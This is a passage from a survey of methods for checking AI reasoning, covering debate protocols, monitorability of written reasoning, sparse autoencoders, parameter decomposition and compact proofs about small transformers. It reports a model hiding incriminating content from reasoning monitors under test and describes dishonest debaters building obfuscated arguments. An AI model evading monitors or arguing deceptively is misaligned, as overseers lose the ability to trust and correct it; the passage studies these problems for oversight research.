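Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *LeanPRM*, took their labels from Lean, a program that checks formal proofs. A language model writes each step of a proof twice, once in English and once in Lean's language, without seeing Lean's output. Lean then checks the formal version. Steps before the first failure are labelled "correct", and the failing step and everything after it are labelled "incorrect". A second model tries to sort out cases where only the formal code was at fault. This produced 152,000 labelled steps without human labelling.

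They used the labels to train a small checker with four billion parameters, which reads only English. The table compares it with the same model trained on Lightman and colleagues' human labels, and with two large commercial models. Scores are in per cent. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies on sound and flawed proofs, so guessing gives 50. F1 is another average over the two groups.

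| Test and measure | Small, human labels | Small, Lean labels | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeanPRM-Bench, every step labelled correctly | 60.3 | 74.7 | 75.3 | 78.3 |
| Hard2Verify, balanced accuracy | 63.1 | 72.8 | 85.5 | 86.0 |
| IMO-GradingBench, balanced accuracy | 57.0 | 66.4 | 83.2 | 85.4 |
| ProcessBench, F1 | 83.0 | 74.9 | 79.8 | 84.7 |
| PRMBench, first error located | 43.3 | 47.4 | 47.1 | 48.6 |

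Even strong 2026 models misjudge about one proof in seven on the two tests that measure balanced accuracy. They are accurate enough to pick the better of two proofs most of the time, but not nearly accurate enough to certify one. PRMBench is harder to interpret because the untrained small model scored 42.5, only six points below the best commercial model. This suggests that the similar scores in the forties reflect the test more than the checkers.

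The LeanPRM-Bench labels aren't fully reliable either. When Claude Opus 5 read a sample of proofs from the unfiltered data without seeing the labels, it disputed only 1 of the 52 labelled correct, but found no error in 20 of the 47 labelled incorrect. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues then removed every proof whose first failure was in the formal code. Opus 5 still judged 13 of 30 flagged steps to be sound in the two largest classes of remaining failures. Four commercial models all disagreed with the labels on the same 26 of the benchmark's 200 proofs, and some of those labels may be wrong.

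A learned checker is also a model, and another model can learn to fool it. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) makes this objection and recommends checking steps with ordinary programs wherever possible.

### When a machine checks every step

Formal proofs take that advice as far as it goes. A small example appears in *Step-Wise Formal Verification*, where the task is to prove that A → (B → A) holds for any propositions A and B. Written out in full, the proof is:

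1. Assume A.
2. Assume B.
3. A holds, by line 1.
4. Therefore B → A, from lines 2 and 3. This closes the assumption B.
5. Therefore A → (B → A), from lines 1 and 4. This closes the assumption A.

The checker compares every line with a fixed list of rules and confirms that the lines it cites really exist and are still available. After line 5 no assumption remains open, so the theorem holds unconditionally. This is assume-guarantee reasoning in its purest form. The steps are the parts, the checker has verified each of them, the rules of logic join them, and the conclusion covers every A and B. The arithmetic of chained errors doesn't apply, because no step has a small chance of being wrong. (The checking program itself could have a bug, but it is the same program for every proof.)

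A formally checked proof establishes the theorem only as written in the formal language. Somebody still has to confirm that this is the intended theorem and that any English version of the proof matches the formal one. The LeanPRM pipeline used a language model for that comparison, so a label of "correct" depends partly on a model's judgement even though Lean accepted the proof.

The audit shows that when Lean accepts a proof, an error is very unlikely, but when Lean rejects one, the mathematics may be fine and the code badly written. Accepting only machine-checked proofs would therefore be safe but would exclude a lot of good work. Most of what people ask language models also has no formal version, since nobody knows how to state in Lean, for example, that a biography is fair to its subject.

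### Splitting the question

Factored cognition is meant for such questions. On the podcast AXRP (2021), the researcher Beth Barnes described one way to train a model with it. A model first learns to imitate a person doing small tasks. The person then takes on a larger task and passes pieces of it to the model, and a second model learns to imitate this combined process. The second model thus imitates a tree of questions two levels deep. Repeating the procedure adds more levels.

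Since each sub-question goes to a copy that sees nothing else, a sub-answer can't draw on a shortcut from the original question. But somebody still has to check that the sub-answers are right and that they settle the main question. The number of sub-questions also grows quickly: if each question is split into three, there are 59,049 after ten levels of splitting.

Debate is meant to avoid the need to check every claim. In the original proposal, *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), two AI systems take turns making short statements, and a human judges which one gave the more useful and true information. In the recursive version, one debater challenges a single claim, the other breaks that claim into smaller ones, and so on until the disagreement is about something a human can judge. An argument with ten levels of claims then needs only ten choices of which claim to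 challenge. This matters because, as *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out, a computation that is short for an AI may be far too long to write out in a form that humans can check.

The early theory showed that a judge with little computing power could settle very hard questions this way if the debaters had unlimited computing power, because an honest debater would then always know which claim to challenge.

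### Flaws that nobody can find cheaply

Real debaters have limits. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported that when people tried debate on physics questions, a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. They call this the *obfuscated argument* problem.

Their simplest example concerns RSA-2048, a number 617 digits long. Fast tests show that it isn't prime, but nobody has published its factors. A dishonest debater can still argue that it has no prime factors by choosing a number X and claiming that none are below X and none are above it. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false, but it would have to factor RSA-2048 to say reliably which one to attack.

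Barnes and Christiano doubt that this trick would work, since a judge could learn to distrust it. The physics arguments were more worrying because they looked like honest ones. In Barnes and Christiano's recipe for such arguments, the debater makes a series of claims that help their case and sound like something an honest debater would say. Each claim would probably be true if the debater's answer were right, and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. When the answer is wrong, about five out of ten such claims will be false, and if the claims are independent, the chance that all ten are true is about one in a thousand. Neither the debater nor the opponent knows which claims are false.

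Checking steps at random doesn't help much. If a dishonest argument has 10,000 steps and one flaw, a judge who checks 100 of them has a 1% chance of finding it. Otherwise, the judge sees only correct steps, just as they would in an honest argument. The judge also can't infer much from an argument's length, because honest arguments are often long too. After more than 20 claims, only one branch of an honest answer about icebergs had reached something a judge could decide.

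They conclude that we can trust an argument only if it is small enough to search for flaws, or robust enough to survive a few, and they believe many important decisions have no such argument. An expert may be 90% sure of something from long experience but unable to write down a case that a layperson could check line by line.

They did find remedies for other problems, including the one that makes claim-by-claim scoring fail. Every round of their debate includes an extra question about which answer is better, given the claims so far. If all the claims are true but the implication is false, the honest debater can use that question to challenge the implication.

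### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, changed the task of the second debater, which no longer has to find the flaw. It only has to say how likely each claim is. The protocol goes as follows:

1. The prover answers a yes-or-no question. The estimator gives its probability that the true answer is yes, and the prover earns a small reward if its answer agrees with that estimate.
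2. The prover says whether the estimator's latest probability is too high, too low or about right, and breaks the question into a few claims.
3. The estimator gives a probability to every combination of true and false claims.
4. These new numbers imply a probability for the question they came from. The prover earns the difference between this and the estimator's earlier figure if it named the right direction, and loses the difference if it named the wrong one.
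5. The prover picks one of the claims, which becomes the question for the next round.
6. In the last round, a human's judgement takes the place of the estimator's new numbers.

Suppose the prover claims that a number is prime when it is the product of two large primes. The smaller factor must be below the number's square root, so the prover splits the candidates up to the square root into ten ranges and claims, for each range, that it contains no factor. Nine of these claims are true and one is false, but neither side knows which.

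The estimator can run a fast primality test, so it gives the answer "prime" a probability of zero. It then treats exactly one of the ten claims as false, with each equally likely to be the false one. Every claim therefore gets 90%, but the probability that all ten are true is still zero, which agrees with the first estimate. The estimator has to rate combinations of claims because multiplying ten separate ratings of 90% would give 35% instead. The prover must then bet that one of the 90% figures is too high or too low. Without knowing where the factor is, it gains nothing on average from either bet.

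The weakness appears when the number really is prime and an honest prover makes the same ten claims. A dishonest estimator can give the same numbers. Each is wrong by only 10 points, so the prover can win little by challenging any of them, but together the errors turn a certain "yes" into a certain "no".

Brown-Cohen and colleagues rule this out with an assumption called *ρ-stability*. If the estimator's probability for each claim is wrong by at most ε, the conclusion may change with probability at most

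ρ · ε

In the example, errors of 0.1 changed the conclusion with certainty, so ρ is 10. In general, when all of q claims must hold, ρ equals q. Arguments from many pieces of evidence do better. Suppose 8 of 12 studies favour a drug, and the claim is that a majority do. Overturning any two of the eight removes the majority. If the two are picked at random, each favourable study has a 1/4 chance of being overturned, so ρ is 4.

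Let d be the number of levels in the breakdown. The main theorem has two halves:

- *Completeness.* If the prover can answer every question in its own breakdown, and the breakdown is ρ-stable, then an honest prover can expect a payoff of at least 1/ρ^(d+1), however powerful the estimator is.
- *Soundness.* For any prover, there is an estimator that needs only moderately more computing power and limits the prover's expected payoff to (the share of questions it answers correctly)/ρ^(d+1), plus a small error η.

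With ρ = 4 and d = 3, an honest prover's expected reward is at least 1/256. A prover that answers correctly 60% of the time has an expected reward of at most 0.6/256 plus η, so training can favour the honest prover if η is small enough. Soundness doesn't require stability, so a prover with an unstable argument loses even when its answer is true. The protocol rejects both unstable and false arguments because it can't distinguish between them.

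This is real progress on the obfuscation problem, but several conditions limit what it guarantees:

- The estimator's size grows with 2^(3q). That is about 33,000 for five claims per round and a billion for ten.
- The proof shows that a suitable estimator exists. Its construction uses the true answers, which nobody has for hard questions, so training would have to find the estimator some other way.
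- The result is about averages. It says how training should reward the debaters over many questions, not that the judge will be right on a given one.
- A further theorem says that if training settles into equilibrium, the prover answers correctly with probability above 1 − 5ε. But the prover's knowledge and the stability condition may each fail on at most ε/ρ^(d+1) of questions. For 95% accuracy with ρ = 4 and d = 3, that is about 4 in 100,000.

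The theorem also treats the human's final judgement as the truth. Three of the paper's authors found and corrected an error in an earlier version's definition of stability. The paper reports no experiments with language models. It suggests that debaters prove mathematical claims in Lean and use the protocol only for claims that rest on noisy evidence, since every step of a mathematical proof must hold.

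### Whether the written steps produced the answer

All these methods check text, and for some purposes it doesn't matter how the model produced it. A proof can be valid even if the model guessed the theorem first and found the proof later. Barnes and Christiano note that even an honest debater may have to give an argument unlike the reasoning that convinced it.

An overseer may read the steps to learn whether a model recommended a plan for the reasons it gave, or whether it will reason the same way next time. Sound steps can't show this if the model reached its decision by another route. A simple test is to change a step and see what the model writes next. If a model writes that Mary Shelley wrote *Frankenstein* and that she was born in 1797, a tester can replace her name with Jane Austen's and let the model continue from there. A model that relies on the written name should now give 1775.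 If it still gives 1797, it got the year from somewhere else. Like the Dallas experiment, this test gives evidence about only one prompt.

Recent evidence suggests that written reasoning is becoming a less dependable guide. OpenAI's *Safety overview* for GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) reports that the model is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information there. These findings come largely from tests in which the model was told to evade monitoring. OpenAI found Astra better behaved than Sol overall and saw no evidence of messages hidden in innocent-looking text, but it concluded that developers need ways to audit models beyond reading their reasoning. Gizmodo points out that several OpenAI researchers had co-written a 2025 paper that called such monitoring valuable but "fragile".

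A model's architecture may widen the gap. In the two-hop experiments, a small network that ran its layers twice could combine facts without writing out any steps. Fortune (2026) reports that Astra uses a looped design of this general kind, and that several safety experts were alarmed. They feared that other companies would copy the technique and extend it until a model's reasoning steps were completely opaque to humans, though they did not claim that it had necessarily made Astra itself harder to monitor. If their fear came true, a step-by-step check would have no readable steps to examine.

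## Splitting a trained language model into features and parameter components

When a model's written steps are missing or misleading, researchers have to look for parts inside the network. Nobody designed those parts, so the first problem is deciding how to divide the network.

A language model can be split along its architecture into neurons (the individual units of an MLP), attention heads or whole layers. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) reviews evidence that none of these divisions works well. Single neurons and attention heads often respond to several unrelated concepts, and models also seem to spread some concepts over several layers.

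One explanation is *superposition*, the hypothesis that a network can represent more concepts than it has neurons, as long as only a few are present at a time. Suppose a layer has two neurons and has to represent three concepts. It can give each concept its own direction, 120 degrees apart:

- A is (1, 0).
- B is (−0.5, 0.87).
- C is (−0.5, −0.87).

The first neuron changes with all three concepts and the second with two of them, so neither represents a single concept, but the concepts can still be recovered. The test for a concept multiplies the layer's vector by that concept's direction, number by number, adds the products, and counts a negative total as zero. If only A is present, the totals for the three concepts are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, so the test finds A at full strength and nothing else. If A and B are both present, the vector is (0.5, 0.87) and the test finds each at only half strength.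 If all three are present, they cancel out and the test finds nothing.

### Sparse autoencoders and their relatives

A *sparse autoencoder* is a small network that searches for such directions when nobody knows them in advance. *BehaviorBox* (2025) writes its two halves, the encoder and the decoder, as

f(x) = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = f(x) W_dec + b_dec

Here x is a vector of activations from the model and f(x) is a much longer list of feature strengths. The function σ turns negative numbers into zeros. Each row of W_dec is the direction of one feature, and the full set of directions is called a dictionary. The decoder adds up the active features' directions, weighted by their strengths, to get x̂, a copy of x. (The two b terms are learned offsets.)

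Training has two aims, an accurate copy and few active features. A common version minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ · (sum of the feature strengths)

where λ sets the price of an active feature. Another version, called TopK, keeps the k strongest features and sets the rest to zero.

A *transcoder* has the same two halves, but it predicts an MLP's output from the MLP's input, so it can replace the MLP. In a cross-layer transcoder, one feature can contribute to the output of several later layers. The Dallas experiment replaced the model's MLPs with a transcoder of this kind. A *crosscoder* uses one set of features to reconstruct the activations of several layers at once, so a concept that persists across layers needs only one feature. Researchers have used crosscoder features in a proof about a small transformer.

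To draw a circuit such as the Dallas graph, researchers calculate how strongly each active feature affects the later ones. A simple measure of the link from feature i to feature j is

aᵢ · (∂aⱼ/∂aᵢ)

which is the strength of the earlier feature times the rate at which the later one changes with it. Removing the weak links leaves a graph small enough to read. Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026), in *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, define a circuit as a sparse part of the network's computation graph that is sufficient to reproduce a given behaviour.

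They also show that one link's importance can depend on another. For example, suppose a component multiplies two incoming signals that both equal 1. Removing either signal, or both, lowers the output by 1. The separate effects add up to 2, so scores for single links don't always add up to the effect of the whole circuit. Tan and colleagues know of no established way to get a unique or provably correct circuit for a real transformer, and they test their own method on networks built to contain a known circuit.

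### Different runs find different features

If a dictionary lists the model's own parts, training a second one on the same data should give the same list. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this by training dictionaries that differed only in their random starting values. They used an algorithm to pair each feature in one dictionary with a feature in the other, maximising total similarity. They counted a feature as shared if matching by encoder directions and matching by decoder directions gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both cases.

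Only 30% of the features were shared for a dictionary of 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B, and 42% were shared for one of about 32,000 features on Pythia, a model with 160 million parameters. Even with nine dictionaries for Pythia, about 35% of the features in any one had no match in the other eight.

The unmatched features were less interpretable on average, but many were still clear. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. The closest feature to it in the other dictionary responded to short groups of characters inside longer words.

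These results cast doubt on some researchers' hope of listing all of a model's features and then using the list to check claims such as "the model will never lie". If every run misses clear features that other runs find, a dictionary without a feature for lying is weak evidence that the model has none. The features found also depend on the text used to train the dictionary. Sharkey and colleagues cite work in which dictionaries trained on general text had no good feature for refusing harmful requests, while dictionaries trained on chats did.

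An accurate copy of the activations also doesn't show that the features are stable. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared dictionaries trained on small amounts of data with a reference trained on 500 million tokens. Dictionaries trained on only 5 million tokens copied the activations almost as well as the reference did. But for one type of dictionary on Gemma-2-2B, only 2% of the features strictly matched the reference's after 5 million tokens, and 29% did after 50 million.

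They also proved that the features from two runs will converge as data grows if four conditions hold: both runs pursue the same objective, the samples represent the same underlying data, training gets close to the best solution, and only one set of features is best. More data helps with the second condition but can't make the best solution unique. Paulo and Belrose attribute the failure to converge to the third condition, since the training objective has many local optima where a run can settle.

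### Features that split, and features that disappear

A broad feature in a small dictionary often becomes several narrow ones in a larger dictionary, which is known as *feature splitting*. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) compared transcoders with about 4,000 and 32,000 features on the same small model. Of the features in use in the smaller transcoder, 57% had two or more close matches in the larger one. In the extreme case, a dictionary could have one feature for every training example, which would explain nothing.

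Conversely, a narrow feature can absorb part of a broad one. Suppose a dictionary has a feature for words that start with L and another, at right angles to it, for the word "lion". On "lion", both have strength 1, and the penalty is 2. A single feature that points halfway between them can represent both with strength √2, for a penalty of 1.41. Training therefore favours a "lion" feature that includes the initial L, and the broad feature does not activate on a word it should cover. A monitor that relies on a general deception feature could miss particular kinds of deception for the same reason.

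### Errors in the stand-in

The copies are also imperfect. Sharkey and colleagues report that inserting a dictionary of 16 million features into GPT-4 made its predictions as poor as those of a model trained with a tenth of the computing power.

Errors grow when several parts of a model are replaced at once. Bushnaq and colleagues trained a separate transcoder for each of a model's four MLPs. Replacing one MLP with its transcoder raised the model's prediction loss by 0.13 to 0.19 on average, but replacing all four raised it by 0.56 to 0.99, somewhat more than four times as much. Each transcoder was trained on inputs from the original model, but when all four were used together, the later ones received inputs that contained the earlier ones' errors.

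Training the four transcoders together avoided this, but they then did badly on clean inputs. They had learned to correct each other's mistakes as well as to imitate the MLPs. In both cases, a part that was accurate under some conditions failed under others, much like the functions whose ranges didn't fit together.

### Good labels on a random network

People usually judge a feature by how well a written description of it predicts where the feature is active in new text. A language model writes the description after reading passages that activate the feature. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) applied this test to transformers with random weights. The features from these models scored about as well as those from trained transformers.

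A network with random weights has learned nothing about language, but its activations still depend on the words it receives, so a dictionary can find features that track words. A high score therefore shows that a feature tracks something in the text, but it doesn't show whether the model learned the feature or uses it, which requires a different kind of test.

### What defenders of dictionaries answer

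Several of these objections have good replies. The instability, for example, depends partly on the method. Paulo and Belrose found more agreement between dictionaries trained with the penalty on feature strengths than between TopK dictionaries, and earlier studies of smaller dictionaries trained with the penalty found that they shared over 90% of their features.

The disagreement may also be less serious than it looks, and Ghosh and colleagues describe two studies that support this view. Lan and colleagues found that the features span similar spaces even in different language models. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable features carry little of the information needed to rebuild the activations or predict the next token. They also found that these features cluster in small subspaces that recur between runs.

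Two surveyors can describe the same places with different coordinates if one measures along axes running north and east and the other uses north-east and south-east. If two dictionaries differ only in this way, statements about a whole subspace hold for both, but a statement about one feature, such as "feature 4,012 is never active on safe requests", holds only for the dictionary it came from.

In support of the labels, defenders can cite experiments that change a feature and observe the effect, such as the swap of Texas for California. Nothing similar could happen in a random network, and the evidence doesn't depend on the dictionary being unique. Paulo and Belrose themselves still regard dictionaries as one useful, practical way to divide up the activations.

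### Dividing the weights instead

A model's weights carry out its computations, and its activations are the results. *Parameter decomposition* therefore divides the weights. The pieces must add up to the original weights, each should be as simple as possible, and only a few should be needed for any one input.

A small matrix shows why the second requirement matters. Let W have rows (1, 1) and (2, −2). We can split it in two ways:

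- *By rows.* One piece keeps the first row and has zeros in the second, and the other piece does the reverse.
- *By columns.* One piece keeps the first column and has zeros in the second, and the other piece does the reverse.

Both pairs add up to W. Suppose the network only ever receives the inputs (1, 1) and (1, −1). W turns the first into (2, 0) and the second into (0, 4). The split by rows needs only one piece for each input, because the other piece maps that input to zero, while the split by columns needs both pieces for both inputs. The split by rows therefore better describes what this network does with its inputs.

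All four pieces have rank one, the lowest rank a nonzero matrix can have. This means that each piece reads a single direction in its input and writes a single direction in its output.

The first method of this kind, Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition, used gradients to estimate the importance of each piece, ran the network with only the k most important pieces, and trained them to reproduce the original output. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) reports that memory ran out quickly because each piece was as large as the whole network. The user had to choose k in advance, and the method found the right pieces only for a narrow range of settings. Gradients are also often a poor guide to what happens when a piece is actually removed.

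Their replacement works as follows:

1. Write each weight matrix as a sum of rank-one pieces. There may be more pieces than the matrix has rows or columns, which allows for superposition.
2. Train a second function to give each piece an importance g between 0 and 1 for the current input.
3. Multiply each piece by m = g + (1 − g) · r, where r is a random number between 0 and 1. A piece with g = 1 stays fully on, and a piece with g = 0 can end up anywhere between off and on.
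4. Run the network with these altered pieces and penalise any change in its output.
5. Penalise high importances as well, so that the function marks as many pieces as it can as unneeded.

Training also penalises any difference between the sum of the pieces and the original weights. The method recovered the known mechanisms of several toy networks, including two that the older method could not handle.

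### Why choose the worst ablation

Setting r to random values tests whether the unneeded pieces are harmless on average. The 2026 method, adversarial parameter decomposition, adds a second test in which an optimiser adjusts r to change the output as much as possible.

The difference can be large. Suppose a network has 100 pieces marked as unneeded, of which 50 each push some output up by 1 and 50 each push it down by 1. Removing all of them leaves the output unchanged because their effects cancel. Turning each one down by a random amount typically changes the output by about 3. An opponent who removes only the pieces that push down changes it by 50, far more than in either of the first two tests.

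The stricter test also rules out a false explanation that would pass a simpler test. A researcher could give every training input its own piece, built to produce the right output for that input alone. The simpler test keeps only that piece, so the output is perfect, even though the pieces are just a lookup table and don't show how the network works. This explanation fails the stricter test because the other pieces are turned on by various amounts and interfere with the output.

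Bushnaq and colleagues want this robustness so that explanations of a network's behaviour on single inputs can be combined into an explanation of its behaviour as a whole. If the pieces in S₁ account for the output on one input and the pieces in S₂ account for it on another, a network with the pieces from both sets should still give about the right output on both inputs. This fails if pieces that are unneeded on one input spoil the output there when they are included to explain another input.

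### Results on a small language model

Bushnaq and colleagues applied the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They divided its 24 weight matrices into 38,912 rank-one pieces, about 10,000 of which were in use. Processing a token required 205 pieces on average.

Some pieces had clear roles, such as responding to the word "it" or to words about time. Most pieces in the attention layers spanned several heads. One pair made many heads in the same layer attend to recent tokens. Researchers who study one head at a time would see only part of that mechanism.

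The clearest case study uses the sentence "The princess lost her crown." After "lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. The researchers looked for the smallest set of pieces that would still produce this word. When they ran only the selected pieces, six were enough. Four carried information about gender forward from "princess", and two responded to the verb and favoured a pronoun. When they searched again and required the circuit to withstand random and chosen ablations too, they needed 150 pieces. They then tested both circuits in three ways, and got these probabilities for "her":

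| Pieces in the circuit | All other pieces off | Others on by random amounts | Others set to do the most damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.895 | 0.969 | below 0.0005 |
| 150 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.443 |

The six-piece circuit is easy to understand and also works for "The lady lost her crown." However, it leaves out most of what matters, including whatever stops the model from predicting other words. Only the third test shows this, although the circuit looks like a complete explanation by the first two. The larger circuit is also incomplete, since the probability it assigns drops well below the model's.

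In a second example, the simple test missed a cause. The model had to predict the closing bracket in "< u , v >". At the position just before that bracket, the researchers removed the pieces that write the second attention layer's output. Removing them from the whole model lowered the bracket's probability from 0.547 to 0.015. In the simple test, which removes them from the circuit and keeps everything outside it off, the probability stayed near 1, wrongly suggesting that the layer didn't matter.

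This is a problem for much of the earlier work on circuits, where researchers commonly found circuits by switching off everything else. Bushnaq and colleagues think most circuits found this way are probably unfaithful, though their evidence comes from a few prompts on one small model.

The pieces also rarely split. The number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 when the method was given eight times as many pieces to work with. Only 2.7% of the pieces in the smallest version had two or more close matches in the largest, compared with 57% for the transcoders.

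### How far the results go

Running only the pieces marked as important raises the model's prediction loss from 2.71 to 2.94, which the original model had reached after about 12% of its training. So the pieces leave out much of what the model learned later.

The decomposition also fails its own strict test if the search for a harmful ablation runs long enough. Bushnaq and colleagues measured the change in the model's output probabilities with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, for which 0 means no change. The divergence was 0.83 after 20 search steps, 25 after 160 and 40 after 320. A model that gave all 50,277 tokens the same probability would score at most 10.8. The statement "any combination of unneeded pieces can be removed without changing the output" is precise enough to be a specification, but it is false for this decomposition.

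Requiring robustness to ablations chosen by an opponent may also be too strict. In a network with superposition, hundreds of inactive mechanisms each add a little noise, which mostly cancels. An opponent can remove the half that pushes one way, as in the example with 100 pieces, even though the network isn't using those mechanisms. To limit this, the researchers made the opponent use the same settings for a whole batch of inputs. They say they don't know how much robustness is enough, and suggest focusing on ablations that somebody might actually perform. That is reasonable for editing or studying a model, but a proof needs an exact statement of which ablations are permitted.

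The method also still doesn't divide a network the same way every time. Across runs with different random starts, the directions that the pieces read and write had an average best-match similarity of about 0.5, compared with 0.81 for ordinary transcoders trained one layer at a time. The researchers suspect there may be many equally faithful ways to divide a network. If so, a claim about the network would have to hold for all of them or be stated for a specific one.

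A circuit drawn from these pieces shows which ones influence which, but it isn't enough to calculate the model's output. Proving anything about the output also requires knowing what the nonlinear functions between the pieces do.

The pieces have some practical use. The researchers changed a single piece by hand to make the model complete emoticons with the letter "o". They had picked this task because it seemed to involve few pieces, and ordinary fine-tuning on 947 examples worked better and had fewer side effects.

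### Training a model to be separable

Another approach is to build the model so that its parts are easy to find. Sharkey and colleagues list several ways to do this, such as forcing activations into a discrete code, allowing only a few neurons to be active, or dividing a layer into many small experts that rarely run together. Many of these models performed worse than ordinary ones, and superposition often reappeared elsewhere.

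In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (November 2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained transformers in which most weights had to be zero, so each neuron was connected to only a few others. They then removed everything a model didn't need for a simple task, such as closing a Python string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. This often left a small circuit whose neurons matched natural concepts, with few enough connections for a person to follow.

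Among models of the same size, those with fewer nonzero weights were easier to understand but less capable. Larger models offered a better trade-off, but the researchers had difficulty keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. That is far fewer weights than Llama 3 8B has, let alone current commercial models.

Decomposition applies to the model people want to use, but the pieces it finds are approximate and may not be unique. A weight-sparse model is built with few connections, so nobody has to estimate where they are, but it is a different and weaker model. Gao and colleagues also reported early attempts to link a sparse model to an existing dense one, so that the sparse model's circuits could help explain the dense model. Those explanations would be only as reliable as the link between the two models.

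## Proving the accuracy of a small transformer from its parts

Circuits for language models don't yet support proofs, but researchers have made more progress with networks of a few thousand weights, whose parts they understand well enough to calculate the output. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) is the founding study.

Anyone can prove a model's accuracy on a finite set of inputs by running it on all of them, and the record of that run is the proof. Most input sets are too large for this. Gross and colleagues reasoned that someone who knows how a model works should be able to write a shorter proof. Such a proof, called a *compact proof*, establishes a minimum accuracy with much less computation than running the model on every input.

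### Finding the largest of four numbers

The models receive four numbers from 0 to 63 and must output the largest. There are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs, and training used fewer than 2.5% of them. The researchers trained 151 models from different random starts, and the models were right 99.92% of the time on average.

Each model is a transformer with one layer, one attention head and no MLP. It reads its answer off at the last position. Simple algebra splits its calculation into three parts:

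- *The QK circuit* (for "query" and "key") decides how much attention the last position pays to each number.
- *The OV circuit* (for "output" and "value") decides what attending to a number adds to the score of each possible answer.
- *The direct path* carries the last number to the output without going through the attention head.

The model's logits are the sum of the direct path's contribution and the attention-weighted OV contributions. This decomposition is exact, unlike a sparse autoencoder's reconstructions, which are approximate.

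The researchers found that the model uses a simple method, attending more to larger numbers and copying the number it attends to. Each step up in a number raises its attention score by about 1.24, which multiplies its share of attention by 3.4. The OV circuit does the copying, so attending to 50 raises the score of the answer "50" about 22 points more than it raises the average score of the other answers. The direct path contributes only about 2.5 points in either direction, and the order of the numbers hardly matters.

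With the input 12, 50, 46, 3, the number 50 gets about 140 times as much attention as 46 because it is four steps higher. That is 99.3% of the total attention, and almost all the rest goes to 46. If both numbers are typical, copying puts the answer "50" about 21 points ahead of "46". The direct path could change that lead by about 5 points, so the model answers 50. If we replace 46 with 49, the attention splits 77% to 23% and the lead falls to about 12 points, which is still enough for the model to answer 50.

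### Assuming the worst about the rest

That trace uses average values and covers two inputs, but a proof has to hold for every input it counts as correct. Gross and colleagues therefore do exact calculations for the parts of the model they understand, and assume that everything else takes the most damaging values. They call this *pessimal ablation*. Bushnaq and colleagues also searched for harmful ablations, but a search can miss the worst case. Gross and colleagues prove that the real values cannot do more damage than the assumed ones.

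Every proof consists of an argument on paper that a certain computation never overstates the accuracy of any model with this architecture, and a run of that computation on one model's weights. The researchers tried 102 versions, which fall into three groups.

*Brute force* runs the model on all 16.8 million inputs. It gives the exact accuracy but no insight.

*The cubic proof* checks combinations of only three numbers: the largest, the last, and one other. To see why this is enough, take 12, 50, 46, 3 again and consider any one wrong answer. Let F be the combined push that 50 and 3 give towards this answer and away from the right one, and let p and q be the pushes from 12 and 46, all weighted by attention. The wrong answer loses if F + p + q is negative. Now suppose that it also loses on the simpler inputs 12, 50, 12, 3 and 46, 50, 46, 3. Leaving position aside, this means

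F + 2p < 0 and F + 2q < 0

Adding these and halving gives F + p + q < 0, so the mixed input is safe whenever both simpler ones are. The proof then accounts for the effects of position by assuming the worst order. There are at most 64³ (about 262,000) combinations of three numbers, so the proof has far fewer cases to check.

*Sub-cubic proofs* avoid even the combinations of three. They ignore which smaller numbers are present and assume only that all of them lie at least some distance below the largest. If A is the share of attention on the largest number, the proof can count an input as correct when

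A × (lead from copying the largest number) − (1 − A) × (worst damage from the others) − (worst effect of the direct path) > 0

In the model the researchers studied most closely, the lead over the strongest rival was typically at least 7 points and the worst damage was about 43. If the other three numbers are all four below the largest, A is about 0.98 and the first two terms leave 6 points, just enough to cover the direct path. If they are all one below, A drops to 0.53 and the total is about −16 before subtracting the direct path. The proof therefore fails for such inputs. One of them is 12, 50, 49, 3, which the trace suggested the model gets right by a comfortable margin.

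The results, averaged over the 151 models, were:

| Proof | Operations | Proved accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 2⁴⁷ (about 140 trillion) | 99.92% |
| Cubic | 2²⁵ (about 34 million) | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | 2²¹ (about 2 million) | 70.2% |
| Sub-cubic, without the averaging trick | 2²¹ | 34.9% |
| Sub-cubic, direct path simplified | 2²¹ | 63.3% |
| The same, with a cruder limit on the error | 2²¹ | 0.0003% |

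The bound in the last row is vacuous. It guarantees correct answers on about 57 of the 16.8 million inputs, fewer than the 64 inputs that repeat one number four times. The bound is this low because the proof is weaker, while the model's accuracy is unchanged.

The averaging trick, which accounts for the difference between 70.2% and 34.9%, addresses a problem that arises when combining facts about separate parts. Suppose two parts both depend on the same number y. For some values of y the first part adds 10 points and the second subtracts 10, and for the rest they do the reverse, so the total is always zero. But taking the worst case of each part separately gives −10 twice, for a total of −20, which is impossible because y can't have two values at once. The trick is to calculate the average effect of y on one part and move it into the other before taking any worst cases. In this example the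 two effects then cancel, and the bound is exactly zero.

The methods also work on longer lists. For lists of twenty numbers, brute force would take about 2¹⁴⁸ operations, or 2⁷⁰ times as many as training GPT-3 took. The cubic proof took under two minutes and established an average accuracy of at least 88.4%.

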